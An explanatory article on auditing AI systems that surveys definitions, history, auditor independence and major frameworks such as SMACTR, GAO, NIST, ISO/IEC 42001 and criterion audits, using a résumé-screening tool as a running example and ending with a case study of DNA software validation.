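# Auditing AI systems: objectives, metrics, open reporting and systems built to be audited

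## What an audit of an AI system is

An audit of an AI system is an independent assessment of the system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. The auditee is the organisation whose system or practices are examined. The purpose of an audit is to hold someone accountable for what the auditor finds. Audits are routine in finance, healthcare and food safety but newer in AI, where auditors have examined hiring software, criminal-risk scores, social media feeds and, more recently, the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

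Suppose an employer gets more job applications than its staff can read, so it buys a résumé-scoring tool from a software vendor. Applicants with high scores get an interview, and the others are rejected. An audit here needs a target, which is the tool as this employer runs it. It needs a criterion that the tool either meets or fails, for instance that equally qualified men and women have the same chance of an interview. It needs evidence, such as the scores and the list of applicants who got interviews. The judge has to be someone other than the people who built the tool. Someone must also be able to act on the result. The employer can switch the tool off, a regulator can step in, or a rejected applicant can sue.

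These parts follow the definition that *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) used to select 341 academic audit studies for review. It defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against "articulated expectations", with accountability as its stated or implied aim. *Impact Matters!* (2026), which sets out a way to audit AI projects for sustainability, adopts the same wording. Birhane and colleagues excluded papers that study fairness or safety in the abstract. They also excluded papers about hypothetical models that researchers had trained themselves, since nobody is accountable for a model that nobody uses. They did accept audits that tested a stand-in for the target, such as an audit of Proctorio, a service that watches students during online exams, that tested OpenCV, the open-source software underneath it.

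The target of an audit can be a person or a department rather than software, as Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) note in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*. In the hiring example, an audit of the model alone would miss the problem if the vendor's scoring were sound but the employer applied it to a job it wasn't designed for.

It is debatable whether an audit includes the person who acts on its findings. Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits only produce information, which others then have to understand and use. Birhane and colleagues require audits to aim for accountability, and found that only some of the studies they examined achieved it. Requiring only the aim seems right, since otherwise a careful audit would no longer count as an audit once a regulator ignored it. But an assessment still needs a conceivable recipient to count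 as an audit rather than research.

### Origins

AI auditing took the word "audit" from the study of discrimination, not from accounting. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed field experiments, which they called audits, to detect racial discrimination by landlords. Lecture slides from Penn HCI, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, start the history earlier, with British anti-discrimination law in the 1960s. In a common version of the experiment, researchers send employers equivalent résumés and change only the name, using Emily on one and Lakisha on another. They assign the names to employers at random, so a difference in replies suggests that the name caused it.

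In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used names in a similar way to study a machine. She found that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. A year later, in *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) named the practice the "algorithm audit". Housing studies had estimated how common discrimination was among landlords as a group. Sandvig and colleagues expected an algorithm audit to single out one company, because a single search engine could hold almost the whole market in a country, and they thought that company would probably fight back. They sketched five designs: reading the code, surveying users, sending a platform automated queries, running fake accounts, and recruiting people to act as testers. They thought recruiting testers was the most promising, partly because the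 automated designs might be crimes under US computer-misuse law.

Their opening case, much older than the name, was SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960. It also sold seats on other airlines. Staff noticed that travel agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, and the company arranged the display in its own favour. Agents and competitors noticed the bias. Danaë Metaxa, a computer scientist interviewed in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), counts the rival airlines' collection of search results among the earliest AI audits. The president of American Airlines said the bias was the reason for building the system. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required such systems to disclose the criteria used to order flights, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. The evidence came before the rule, and AI auditors still often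 find a pattern that looks wrong without an agreed standard to judge it by.

Around 2020, some auditing moved inside companies. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, pointed out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) that outsiders usually saw only a system's outputs, and only after launch, when the harm had already reached users. They proposed that a dedicated team of employees audit a product during development, following a procedure called SMACTR, and that the company could abandon the product because of the team's findings. They drew on aerospace, medical devices and finance, where auditors work from records that the audited organization has to keep.

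AI auditing grew out of both undercover tests and financial audits, and definitions still lean towards one or the other. The Marquand House Collective wrote the book *Auditing AI* (2026). The Berkman Klein Center's *Auditing AI* page lists the group's eleven authors, including Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, who also wrote the 2014 paper. As Diakopoulos quotes it, the book defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to an AI system. This definition covers what is evaluated and by what criteria, but not who does the evaluation or why, which Birhane and colleagues include in theirs. Diakopoulos does, however, cite the book for the view that the auditor's independence is the main issue. Metaxa, another of the eleven, describes AI audits more narrowly, as a way to learn how a system behaves without direct access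 to its internals.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite position in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which covers frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. They make "deep, secure access to non-public information" part of the definition of a frontier audit. They disagree with Metaxa less than it seems, because Metaxa describes what auditors can usually do today and hopes that regulators will one day compel companies to cooperate, while Brundage and colleagues describe the access they think auditors ought to get.

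### Evaluation, impact assessment, certification and assurance

Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI* that people use "audit", "evaluation", "impact assessment" and "assurance" interchangeably. This confusion causes practical problems. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, "audit" in a law may mean either a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data.

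Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Counting how many men and how many women the résumé tool passes to interview is an evaluation, and the resulting quantity is a metric. The evaluation becomes part of an audit when an independent person uses it to decide whether the tool meets a criterion. *Audit Cards* (2025) likewise describes the audit as the formal process and the evaluation as a test run within it. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, is also an evaluation. Bogen adds that red-teaming can serve different aims. A search for unforeseen harms benefits from a broad mix of testers who are free to choose their own methods, while a check on one safeguard may call for specialists and a fixed protocol.

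An impact assessment is a forecast of a system's effects. Before the employer switches the tool on, the employer or the vendor might write down who could lose out and how to prevent it. The organisation responsible for the system usually does the assessment itself, so the result is a claim that an auditor can later check.

Certification ends in an official document. Mökander and colleagues describe it as a third party's attestation that something has reached a particular status or level. An audit can provide grounds for a certificate, but it can also end in a list of faults, and a company may commission an audit purely for its own use.

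*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "assurance" for a broader activity than auditing. It describes audits as examining a system's outcomes, mostly after release, to find fault. Assurance also examines the process behind those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and aims to improve the system. The paper takes this distinction from business accounting and acknowledges that other researchers call all of this auditing. The wider use of "audit" is more practical, because the checks that Raji and colleagues designed for products still in development would hardly count as audits under the narrow one.

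Brundage and colleagues instead use "assurance" for the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion deserves, given the evidence the auditor examined and what the auditor took on trust. At the lowest of their four assurance levels, the auditor relies heavily on the company's own information. At the highest, which they say is not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out serious deception. This sense of the word is useful for any audit. In an audit of a résumé tool, for example, a conclusion based on a spreadsheet from the vendor deserves less confidence than the same conclusion based on the raw records.

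### Who audits, and when

An internal audit is done by the auditee's own staff, who must be separate from the team that built the system. If the product team checks its own work, Diakopoulos would call that an evaluation or an assurance exercise. A contracted audit is done by an outside firm that the auditee hires. A third-party audit is done by a body independent of both the developer and the user of the system. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, calls these first-, second- and third-party audits. Several of its cases involve hiring software.

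Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The public learned of this in 2018, though companies rarely disclose internal results. The screening company pymetrics contracted outside researchers, who examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data, and published their methods and results. Critics objected when pymetrics marketed the work as a "third-party audit", because the company had paid for it and several of its employees were co-authors. A competitor, HireVue, hired the consultancy ORCAA, which studied documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. HireVue then required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the report, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results.

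The pymetrics dispute was partly about terminology that is still unsettled. Birhane and colleagues count a hired firm as an internal auditor because it has a contract with the organisation it audits. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, list recognised audit firms among external auditors. For Kim and colleagues, a "third party" is anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, could include other employees of the same company. Bogen's approach is more informative than these labels. She asks whether the developer or deployer controls which systems the assessor sees, what questions the assessor may ask, and whether the findings are made public. If the vendor of the résumé tool commissions an audit and the employer shows it to applicants, the auditor may be independent of the employer but still depend on the vendor for its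 next contract.

More independent auditors tend to have less access. Employees can read the code and talk to the engineers, while outsiders without a contract often have to rely on what they can observe. *Outsider Oversight* finds that policy proposals have tended to favour audits that the audited company commissions, pays for and controls.

The timing of an audit depends partly on the same thing. An audit can take place before release, during a limited release while the developer is still revising the system, or after the system is in wide use. Before release, the auditor of the résumé tool would have to work with test résumés and guesses about who will apply, and an outsider could take part only if invited or if the law required it. But only an audit at this stage can stop a harm before it reaches anyone, and Diakopoulos considers such audits particularly necessary for rare or high-risk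 situations. After release, the auditor can examine real applications and rejections, and doesn't need the company's consent if enough can be observed from outside. By then, however, people may have been losing interviews for months.

### Auditability and the lifecycle

Auditability is the set of features of a system, and of the organisation around it, that let an outsider check claims about the system. Verma and colleagues distinguish it from transparency and explainability, which are often substituted for it. Transparency means that information about the system is available, while explainability means that people can understand how it reaches its decisions. Neither alone makes a system auditable. Sandvig and colleagues recount that Reddit published much of its ranking code, but expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did. A résumé-screening tool could give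 every rejected applicant a fluent reason but keep no record of the scores, so nobody could test whether the reasons were true.

A system with low auditability can still be audited. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend, has a secret formula. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica audited it from outside and found that, among people who did not go on to reoffend, it labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants. The vendor disputed the charge of bias. Verma and colleagues treat the case as a failure of auditability. Outsiders could see a pattern across thousands of people, but because the formula was secret, neither they nor a defendant could fully check how the tool had arrived at a particular score.

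An auditor's ability to check an AI system depends on what people wrote down or saved at each stage of its lifecycle. These stages overlap in practice, and a developer that retrains a model repeats several of them.

| Stage | Evidence it can leave | For the résumé tool |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Requirements, intended use, risk analysis | What a high score is supposed to predict |
| Data collection | A datasheet on the data's origin and processing | Whose old applications went in, and who had judged them good |
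| Training | Code, settings, checkpoints (saved copies of the model) | The exact version behind a given score |
| Testing | Test results, a model card on performance and intended use | Comparisons of scores between groups of applicants |
| Release | Approvals, instructions, declarations of conformity | The cut-off the employer chose, and who signed it off |
| Use | Logs, complaints, incident reports | Each score and the decision that followed |
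| Retirement | Archived model and logs, reasons for withdrawal | The means to re-examine an old rejection |

US law already requires medical-device makers to keep a design history file, which Raji and colleagues describe as documenting the reviews, tests and changes at every stage of development. AI developers have mostly had no such duty, and Verma and colleagues report that many regard documentation as optional and a waste of time in a fast-moving industry. An auditor with a saved copy of the résumé tool can fill some gaps by running new tests years later, but no test will recover why the vendor treated certain past employees as examples of success if nobody recorded the reason.

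## The main auditing frameworks and what each leaves undone

An auditing framework sets out whom the auditor should interview, which records to request, what to test and what to deliver, and in what order. Without one, each auditor has to invent a procedure, and the results are hard to compare. The right choice of framework depends largely on who is doing the audit. A framework written for employees, who can question the engineers directly, is of little use to an outside firm that sees only what the company sends it. The choice also depends on whether somebody needs a verdict or only a list of findings.

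Few frameworks come with evidence that they work. Kim and colleagues cite a review, by several members of the same group, which found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI had no evidence, even suggestive, that they were usable or effective.

### Checking a product before release

SMACTR takes its name from its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Raji and colleagues explain it through an imaginary consultancy whose audit team examines two products for clients, one that screens reports of possible child abuse and one that triggers the camera in a photo booth when the customer smiles. The team checks each product against the consultancy's five principles, which include privacy and non-discrimination.

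In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could hurt. They look at similar products elsewhere, then write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, but they barely examine the system itself. The product team supplies its requirements document and a statement of the principles it follows. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups in the ethical review, because developers often can't see their own assumptions.

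During mapping, the auditors find out who built what, read the product's history and interview the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. For the abuse-screening tool, a false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The photo booth's failures affect people whose smiles the software misses, including some autistic people. The interviews help the auditors find choices that the product's metrics don't show. For example, accepting more missed cases in return for fewer false alarms is a decision about values, and the auditors should find out who made it.

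Artifact collection starts with a checklist of the documents that should exist, such as the datasheet and the model card. If one is missing, the auditors may write it themselves or make the product team write it. But a datasheet written for the audit is weaker evidence than one written when the data was collected.

The auditors then test the worst risks from the failure analysis. They try to fool the smile detector with unusual images, and they run varied family profiles through the screening tool to see whether it associates abuse with race or poverty. They rate each risk high, mid or low, based on how likely the failure looked in testing and how severe they had judged it to be. In the reflection stage, auditors and engineers agree on what to fix. The photo booth might need more varied training data and a screen that asks customers for permission, while the screening tool might never go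 ahead. All the documents go into a design history file, which the auditors summarise in a report.

The main weakness of SMACTR is that the company writes the principles and employs the auditors. Raji and colleagues acknowledge both problems and regard internal audits as one check among several. They don't say how a company should choose which systems to audit. When auditors find unequal results between groups, Raji and colleagues expect the engineers to ask how close to equal is close enough. They don't answer that question, though they point out that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk. Both clients in the paper are imaginary, so it can't show whether a real audit team could stop a product that its employer wanted to sell.

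### Checking how an organisation manages AI

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, wrote its framework for agencies that buy, build or run AI systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists 31 practices under four principles, with questions, audit procedures and types of evidence to collect for each practice. GAO drew the practices from an expert forum, a literature review and interviews, and had programme officials and specialists validate them.

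The governance principle covers goals, responsibilities, staff and risk management across the organisation, then the specifications and legal compliance of the particular system. The data principle separates the data used to build a model from the data the system receives in operation. This distinction is useful for the résumé tool, which may have been trained on tidy application forms and now receive scanned PDFs. The performance principle has the auditor examine each component and then the whole system, since a sound model can still be part of a bad hiring process. The monitoring principle covers drift, which is gradual change in the incoming data or the model's behaviour, and the conditions under which an agency may use a system more widely.

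An auditor could quickly turn the GAO list into a work plan, and the list covers the years after release much more fully than SMACTR does. But it leaves the agency to set the thresholds. GAO asks for performance metrics that are "precise, consistent, and reproducible" but doesn't say what result is good, and it has the agency decide how much drift is acceptable.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first released in January 2023, is voluntary guidance organised around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It helps an organisation rank its risks but doesn't prescribe how much risk to tolerate. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found AI auditors converging on this framework and the EU's AI Act as their standards, though they consider both too broad to give much direction. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action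 Plan called for NIST to revise the framework and remove its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, so an audit that relies on it should name the version.

An organisation can obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The certificate covers the organisation's AI management system, which means its policies, responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and procedures for correcting faults. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard from 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for firms that certify management systems, for instance on the competence of their auditors and the time they allow for an audit.

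For ISO/IEC 42001 certification, an outsider checks how an organisation manages its AI systems. Kim and colleagues therefore undersell the certificate when they class the standard with the NIST framework as guidance that organisations mainly use on themselves. But a certified résumé-tool vendor could follow every procedure, find that men score higher than women, judge the gap tolerable under its own risk criteria, record the decision and keep its certificate. It could also retrain the model several times between the certifier's visits. The certificate is reasonable evidence that somebody at the vendor is responsible for measuring such gaps, but a buyer who wants to know how large they are has to ask for the measurements.

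### Checking a model that has many uses

An auditor who follows SMACTR or the GAO practices starts from what the system is for. The developer of a large language model often doesn't know this, because other companies will use the model to build products the developer has never heard of. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides auditing into three layers, each of which may need a different auditor.

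A governance audit examines the developer. The auditor reviews how the company manages quality and risk, assembles a dated record of how the model came about, and maps who answers for which failures. This takes privileged access to staff and documents. A model audit examines the language model itself, before anyone adapts it to a product. Since there is no single purpose to test against, Mökander and colleagues recommend choosing properties that matter ethically, carry over predictably into products, and lend themselves to measurement with existing tools. They suggest four:

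- performance on a range of tasks
- robustness to unexpected inputs
- information security, meaning how hard it is to extract the training data
- truthfulness

An application audit examines one product built on the model. The auditor checks that the product's purpose is legal and falls within the uses the developer intended, then studies its effects on people, before release and continuously afterwards. Often the auditor needs only to be able to send inputs and observe outputs.

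The audits at each layer are supposed to inform the others. The model auditor reports the model's limitations, and the application auditor checks whether the product's designers took them into account. Logs from the product go back to the developer, and the governance auditor checks that the developer uses them. If different firms audit the layers and never exchange reports, much of the benefit is lost.

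Suppose the résumé tool runs on a commercial language model. The model auditor could find biases in the training data, but *Auditing large language models* assigns discrimination mostly to the application layer, because what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the context and the jurisdiction. That seems right. But the paper would require governance and model audits and use application audits "more selectively", presumably because one model can have thousands of products built on it. This serves job applicants badly, because the audit most likely to catch the harm would be optional. A regulator that adopts the scheme should at least make application audits compulsory for hiring.

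The model layer also has a problem with construct validity, which is whether a test measures the property it is said to measure. TruthfulQA, one of the suggested tests, has 817 questions in 38 subject areas, and the paper acknowledges that a high score doesn't show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field. None of the four suggested properties directly covers what a model does when it can act by itself, for example by running software or sending messages. Auditors can add properties, and will need to do so for current models.

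### Audits that end in a verdict

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) propose that AI auditors give opinions people can act on, as financial auditors do for investors. They call this a criterion audit. They all work for BABL AI, which sells such audits, so they have both practical experience of the method and a commercial interest in it.

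In a criterion audit, an independent outsider decides whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The auditor first breaks these requirements down into criteria, each precise enough that the evidence should show whether the system meets it. As in finance, the auditee then does most of the measuring. It tests its own system and submits the results with supporting documents. The auditor reviews this evidence, asks for more where necessary, and verifies that it is true, for example by watching an employee repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes a report with a result for each criterion, an overall outcome and a formal opinion, and the system receives a certificate that records whether it passed.

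Lam and colleagues accept that having auditors run the tests themselves may protect better against rubber-stamping. They still prefer that auditors check the company's tests, partly because this is cheaper for companies with dozens or hundreds of algorithms and partly because auditors who run the tests end up judging their own work. The second reason isn't very persuasive, because a company has a much stronger motive to test its own product leniently than an outside auditor has to overlook flaws in their own method. A sensible compromise is to let the company do the routine calculations while the auditor independently repeats the few that decide the outcome.

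Lam and colleagues developed fourteen criteria for audits under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools. The law requires little more than a calculation of how often different groups succeed, and eight of the criteria concern this calculation. The other six, which the law doesn't mention, concern who is accountable for bias and whether the company has assessed the risks. The researchers added these because a calculation is hard to trust without knowing how the company decided what to calculate.

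A criterion audit can only be as good as the law behind it. Almost any tool passes if the law is vague, and the auditor is left working through a checklist if it is too rigid. Under the New York law, an employer complies by having a recent audit and publishing a summary of the results, whether or not the tool passes.

Kim and colleagues replace pass and fail with a grade. Their assessor interviews people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the communities the system affects, about each stage of the lifecycle. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents. A scoring grid, called a maturity matrix, breaks the stages into about forty topics. The assessor rates each topic as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, once for the process people followed, using the interviews, and once for its outcomes, using the collected material.

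If a single topic is rated as lagging, the whole system fails to meet baseline expectations. If the assessor can't rate a topic because they lack access, the overall result is "inadequate access", the lowest of the four grades. This is a good rule because it stops a company from improving its grade by withholding a document.

The team tried the framework on two real systems. The first was a tool that tagged business documents at a large private company, which had already abandoned it. From interviews with four employees, the team learned that managers had pushed the project to show that the business was doing something with AI, with little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had adequately consulted the staff who were supposed to use the tool. The second system was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, and the team interviewed seven people about it. One of its intended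 users wanted to know how the model affected people seeking housing but had no way to find out.

These findings are useful, but they all came from interviews. The team collected no data, performance results or documentation in either pilot, so half of the framework remains untested. On a plain reading of the framework's own rule, an assessor with the same evidence would have to report inadequate access. The pilots also included nobody from the affected communities. The grid needs proofreading, because in two places the top rating for consulting stakeholders requires that their input "has not been incorporated".

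Most of the six practitioners who heard a short presentation of the framework thought auditors could learn it easily. Some expected different assessors to reach different judgments. One said they couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it, which may be the biggest obstacle.

### Choosing a framework

SMACTR is most useful to a company that can still cancel or redesign its product. GAO's practices suit a public body with a system already in use, and a private buyer can also draw good questions from them. Someone who needs a yes-or-no answer on whether a system complies with a particular law needs a criterion audit, provided the law is specific enough to yield criteria. The three layers are for general-purpose models and the products built on them. The framework by Kim and colleagues is worth trying at the planning stage, where its interviews could show that nobody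 wants a project before anyone has paid for it. An auditor can combine any of these with the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues, which show how much the auditor took on trust.

| Framework | Target | Who supplies the criteria | Evidence | Output | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMACTR | A product in development | The company, through its principles | Interviews, internal documents, tests | Risk ratings, repair plan, internal report | The company judges itself |
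| GAO practices | An organisation and its AI system | GAO names the practices, the organisation sets the numbers | Answers to set questions, documents, test results | Findings on each practice | No required level of performance |
| Three layers | A developer, its language model and products built on it | Laws for products, the auditor's choice of properties for models | Staff and records, model tests, product outputs | Linked reports | Weak tests of broad properties |
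| Criterion audit | A system covered by a law or standard | The law, as the auditor interprets it | The company's own tests, which the auditor verifies | Public result and certificate | Inherits the faults of the law |
| Kim and colleagues | A system and the process behind it | The framework's scoring grid | Interviews, data, code, documents | One of four grades, with recommendations | No trial yet with outcome evidence |
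| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | The standard, plus the organisation's own risk criteria | Policies, records, interviews | Certificate | Little about any one model |
| NIST framework | An organisation's AI risks | The organisation | Whatever the organisation collects | Internal risk decisions | No verdict or outside check |

### The résumé tool under two frameworks

Suppose the vendor of the résumé tool runs a SMACTR audit before release. Its audit team first asks what a high score is supposed to predict. The answer might be "success in the job", which the product document might define as a good rating from a manager. In the mapping interviews, an engineer explains that the ratings came from three offices with hardly any women in senior posts. The team adds to its failure analysis that the tool may have learned those managers' preferences, which would cause qualified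 women to lose interviews. The team also asks for the datasheet and finds that nobody wrote one.

During testing, the auditors submit pairs of résumés that differ only in signs of the applicant's sex, such as a first name or membership of a women's chess club. If the scores differ, the auditors can recommend new training data, a different definition of success or not releasing the tool. They can't tell how the tool will treat actual applicants, because testing takes place before anyone has applied. SMACTR also doesn't specify how large a difference in scores is acceptable.

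Suppose an employer in New York has used the tool for a year, and an outside auditor applies the criteria of Lam and colleagues to it. The vendor has to define the tool, which is harder if one program extracts text from the résumé, another scores it and a third sorts the list. It has to justify its choice of data and explain how it learned each applicant's sex and ethnicity. It also has to define success, because the results may differ depending on whether success means passing the employer's cut-off or getting an interview. Because the employer can move the cut-off, the vendor has to disclose the default setting and the one it used in the analysis.

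If 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women pass the cut-off, their selection rates are 30% and 21%. The impact ratio for women is 0.21 divided by 0.30, or 0.70. When a ratio is below 0.8, the criteria require the vendor to justify the disadvantage and the auditor to judge that justification, rather than failing the tool automatically. The vendor must also report the uncertainty in the ratio and use a prescribed statistical test to check whether chance could explain the difference.

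The auditor next asks who at the vendor is accountable for bias, whether that person or committee can influence changes to the product, and whether the vendor has assessed its risks within the past year. Lam and colleagues give an example of how a risk assessment can affect the audit's calculations. If the assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, passing the cut-off is a poor measure of success, because a woman on page four has passed but is unlikely to be contacted. The auditor should then question the calculation even if the impact ratio looks excellent.

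Unlike SMACTR, the criterion audit works with real applicants and produces a public result. It is less likely to uncover the story of the three offices, because the vendor chooses what to put in its risk assessment. The auditor can interview the people who wrote the assessment but has to know what to ask. An employer who wanted both kinds of evidence could require the vendor to hand over its internal audit file and have the outside auditor start with it.

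### The missing pass marks

Auditing frameworks are often criticised, largely fairly, for naming topics without saying what result is good enough. GAO and NIST let the organisation decide what levels are tolerable, and Raji and colleagues leave the question open. The grid by Kim and colleagues does define levels, but many of them differ only in whether a team considered "some", "most" or "all" of the relevant issues. One expert they interviewed repeatedly called the framework too high-level. Shea Brown, a co-author of the criterion audit, argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026) that the missing part is the right content.

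The usual defence for not setting fixed pass marks is that they age quickly, which is true for tests of ability. *Auditing large language models* described the language benchmark GLUE as a way to compare models with humans, but also reported the criticism that such benchmarks soon stop separating good models from better ones. It recommended a harder successor, SuperGLUE, which models have since outgrown too. An auditor who had written a GLUE score into a standard would now be passing every serious language model. A published mark also gives developers a target, and they may raise the score without improving the property it is meant to measure.

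But thresholds for acceptable harm can last a long time. The 0.8 threshold for impact ratios comes from US federal guidelines of 1978 and is still applied, for better or worse, to software that its drafters could not have imagined. Raji and colleagues mention aviation's limit for critical systems, a failure probability of one in a billion per hour of use. Neither figure depends on how capable the system is. Requirements about records also age slowly, because checking that a risk assessment is less than a year old will be as easy in 2040 as it is now.

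A harder problem is that no single threshold suits every system. A mistake rate that is harmless in a photo booth could be disastrous in child protection. Lam and colleagues warn that rules can be too specific to fit every system or so general that every system passes. The New York law is precise in the wrong place, since it prescribes how to calculate the impact ratio but requires no action when the ratio is bad.

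A general framework can therefore reasonably omit the numbers, but an individual audit should not start without them. Before the résumé-tool vendor runs its tests, someone who doesn't work for the vendor should write down what gap between groups would count as a failure, why they chose that figure and when to reconsider it. GAO's practice on drift comes close, but it lets the agency set its own limit, so an agency that expects its system to drift can choose a generous one.

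## Setting the audit's objective, scope and criteria

People usually come to an auditor with a worry that is too vague to test, such as whether a résumé-screening tool is fair. "Fair" could mean that the tool ignores an applicant's sex, that qualified women do as well as qualified men, or that recruiters reconsider good applicants whom the tool has marked down. The same tool might do well on one of these and badly on another. The auditor has to find out which of them people care about, then state it as a claim that evidence could disprove.

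It helps to identify the decision an audit will inform before setting its objective, scope and criteria. An employer deciding whether to renew its licence for a hiring tool needs to know how the tool affects its own applicants, while a regulator deciding whether to ban the tool needs to know how it affects applicants to every employer that uses it. If no result would change anyone's decision, there is little reason to pay for the audit.

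| What to settle | Entry for the résumé tool |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the employer renews the licence in June |
| Target and version | Version 4.2 with a cut-off score of 70, the program that extracts text from résumés, and the recruiters who use the scores |
| People affected | Everyone who applied for a call-centre job in the past year, including those the tool rejected |
| Criteria | The three claims below |
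| Evidence against | Any result outside the stated limits, or missing records that prevent a check |
| Exclusions | The job advertisement, the interviews, and disability, on which the employer holds no data |

The criteria might be these:

- When the auditor submits 1,000 pairs of résumés that differ only in having a man's or a woman's first name, no more than 10 pairs end up on opposite sides of the cut-off.
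- Among applicants whom two experienced recruiters judged qualified without seeing the scores, the share of women who pass the cut-off is at most five percentage points below the share of men.
- When the auditor gives the employer's recruiters 50 strong résumés that the tool scored too low, the recruiters rescue at least 40.

The numbers are invented, and a real employer would have to debate them with a representative of the applicants. Anyone who thinks a limit is too generous can still see whether the tool met it. The tool could pass the first test and fail the second, for instance by ignoring names but marking down career breaks, which more women than men may have. The third tests the common defence that such software only advises and a person decides. The final report needs to list the exclusions, so that readers don't assume the tool treats disabled applicants fairly because the report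 has no findings about disability.

In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 audits of public-facing algorithms. Each study had to present evidence with well-defined outcome measures and investigate potentially harmful behaviour in a system that was influenced by at least one algorithm and used in commerce or public life. Bandy sorted the behaviour into discrimination, distortion, exploitation and misjudgement. A second person independently sorted 12 of the studies, and the two agreed only moderately. After revising the scheme, they agreed on all of another 12. An auditor can test draft criteria similarly, by giving two colleagues the same evidence and checking whether they reach the same verdict.

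### How an audit can meet a standard and miss its purpose

An audit with vague criteria can still look respectable. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens in forensic laboratories, which test DNA software before using it in criminal cases.

A swab from a crime scene may contain DNA from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software compares the mixture with a suspect's DNA and produces a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed than if only other people did. An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed, and a wrong estimate can change the result considerably. In March 2025 the makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said that 91 US laboratories were using it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

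Each laboratory must first carry out its own validation study, which Jin and colleagues treat as an audit. One aim is to establish the range of samples on which the software performs acceptably. In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had established. In another, the judge counted compliance with published standards in favour of admitting the evidence. One of those standards was ASB 018, published in 2020 by a standards board that the American Academy of Forensic Sciences set up.

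Jin and colleagues found five validation reports in a public repository, two from New York City and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. All five covered STRmix and together ran to more than 280 pages. One researcher extracted every relevant requirement in ASB 018 that used the word "shall", took the most lenient reading of any ambiguous wording, and looked in each report for a passage that could satisfy the requirement. The team then worked out the standard's aims from its text and an accompanying factsheet, compared them with what the laboratories had reported, and reread the standard to see how its wording had allowed gaps between the two.

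All five reports could count as compliant, but none used the errors it had found to rule out any type of DNA sample, even though setting such limits was the main purpose of the exercise.

The first problem was that Palm Beach and Maryland tested the software with the true number of contributors, which an analyst on a real case has to estimate. New York's second study used people's estimates, which were too low for 25 of the 40 five-person samples. Several of the false negatives, in which the software wrongly pointed away from a real contributor, came from mixtures with underestimates like these. The same report claimed that a trained analyst would notice an odd result and correct it, but the laboratory did not test whether analysts do.

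The laboratories also rarely stated in advance what result would be good enough. In Maryland's tests the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", though a defence lawyer might have expected lower rates. All five audits tested accuracy only on samples from one person, which are among the easiest, although ASB 018 also allows simple two-person mixtures. Maryland used one four-person sample to test how much results vary when the software analyses the same sample repeatedly, while New York's second study used eight samples of different sizes.

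The laboratories tended to explain away errors. New York's first report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". Colorado responded to several false negatives by simply advising analysts to be cautious in such situations.

Jin and colleagues trace much of this to the wording of ASB 018. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of miscounting contributors, and a laboratory can do both with very little measurement. It calls for test samples that represent the laboratory's casework but doesn't require the laboratory to describe that casework in writing. Because accuracy and the analyst's inputs come under separate requirements, a laboratory can meet both without learning how analysts' mistakes affect accuracy. The standard is also meant to establish the software's "limitations" but doesn't define the word.

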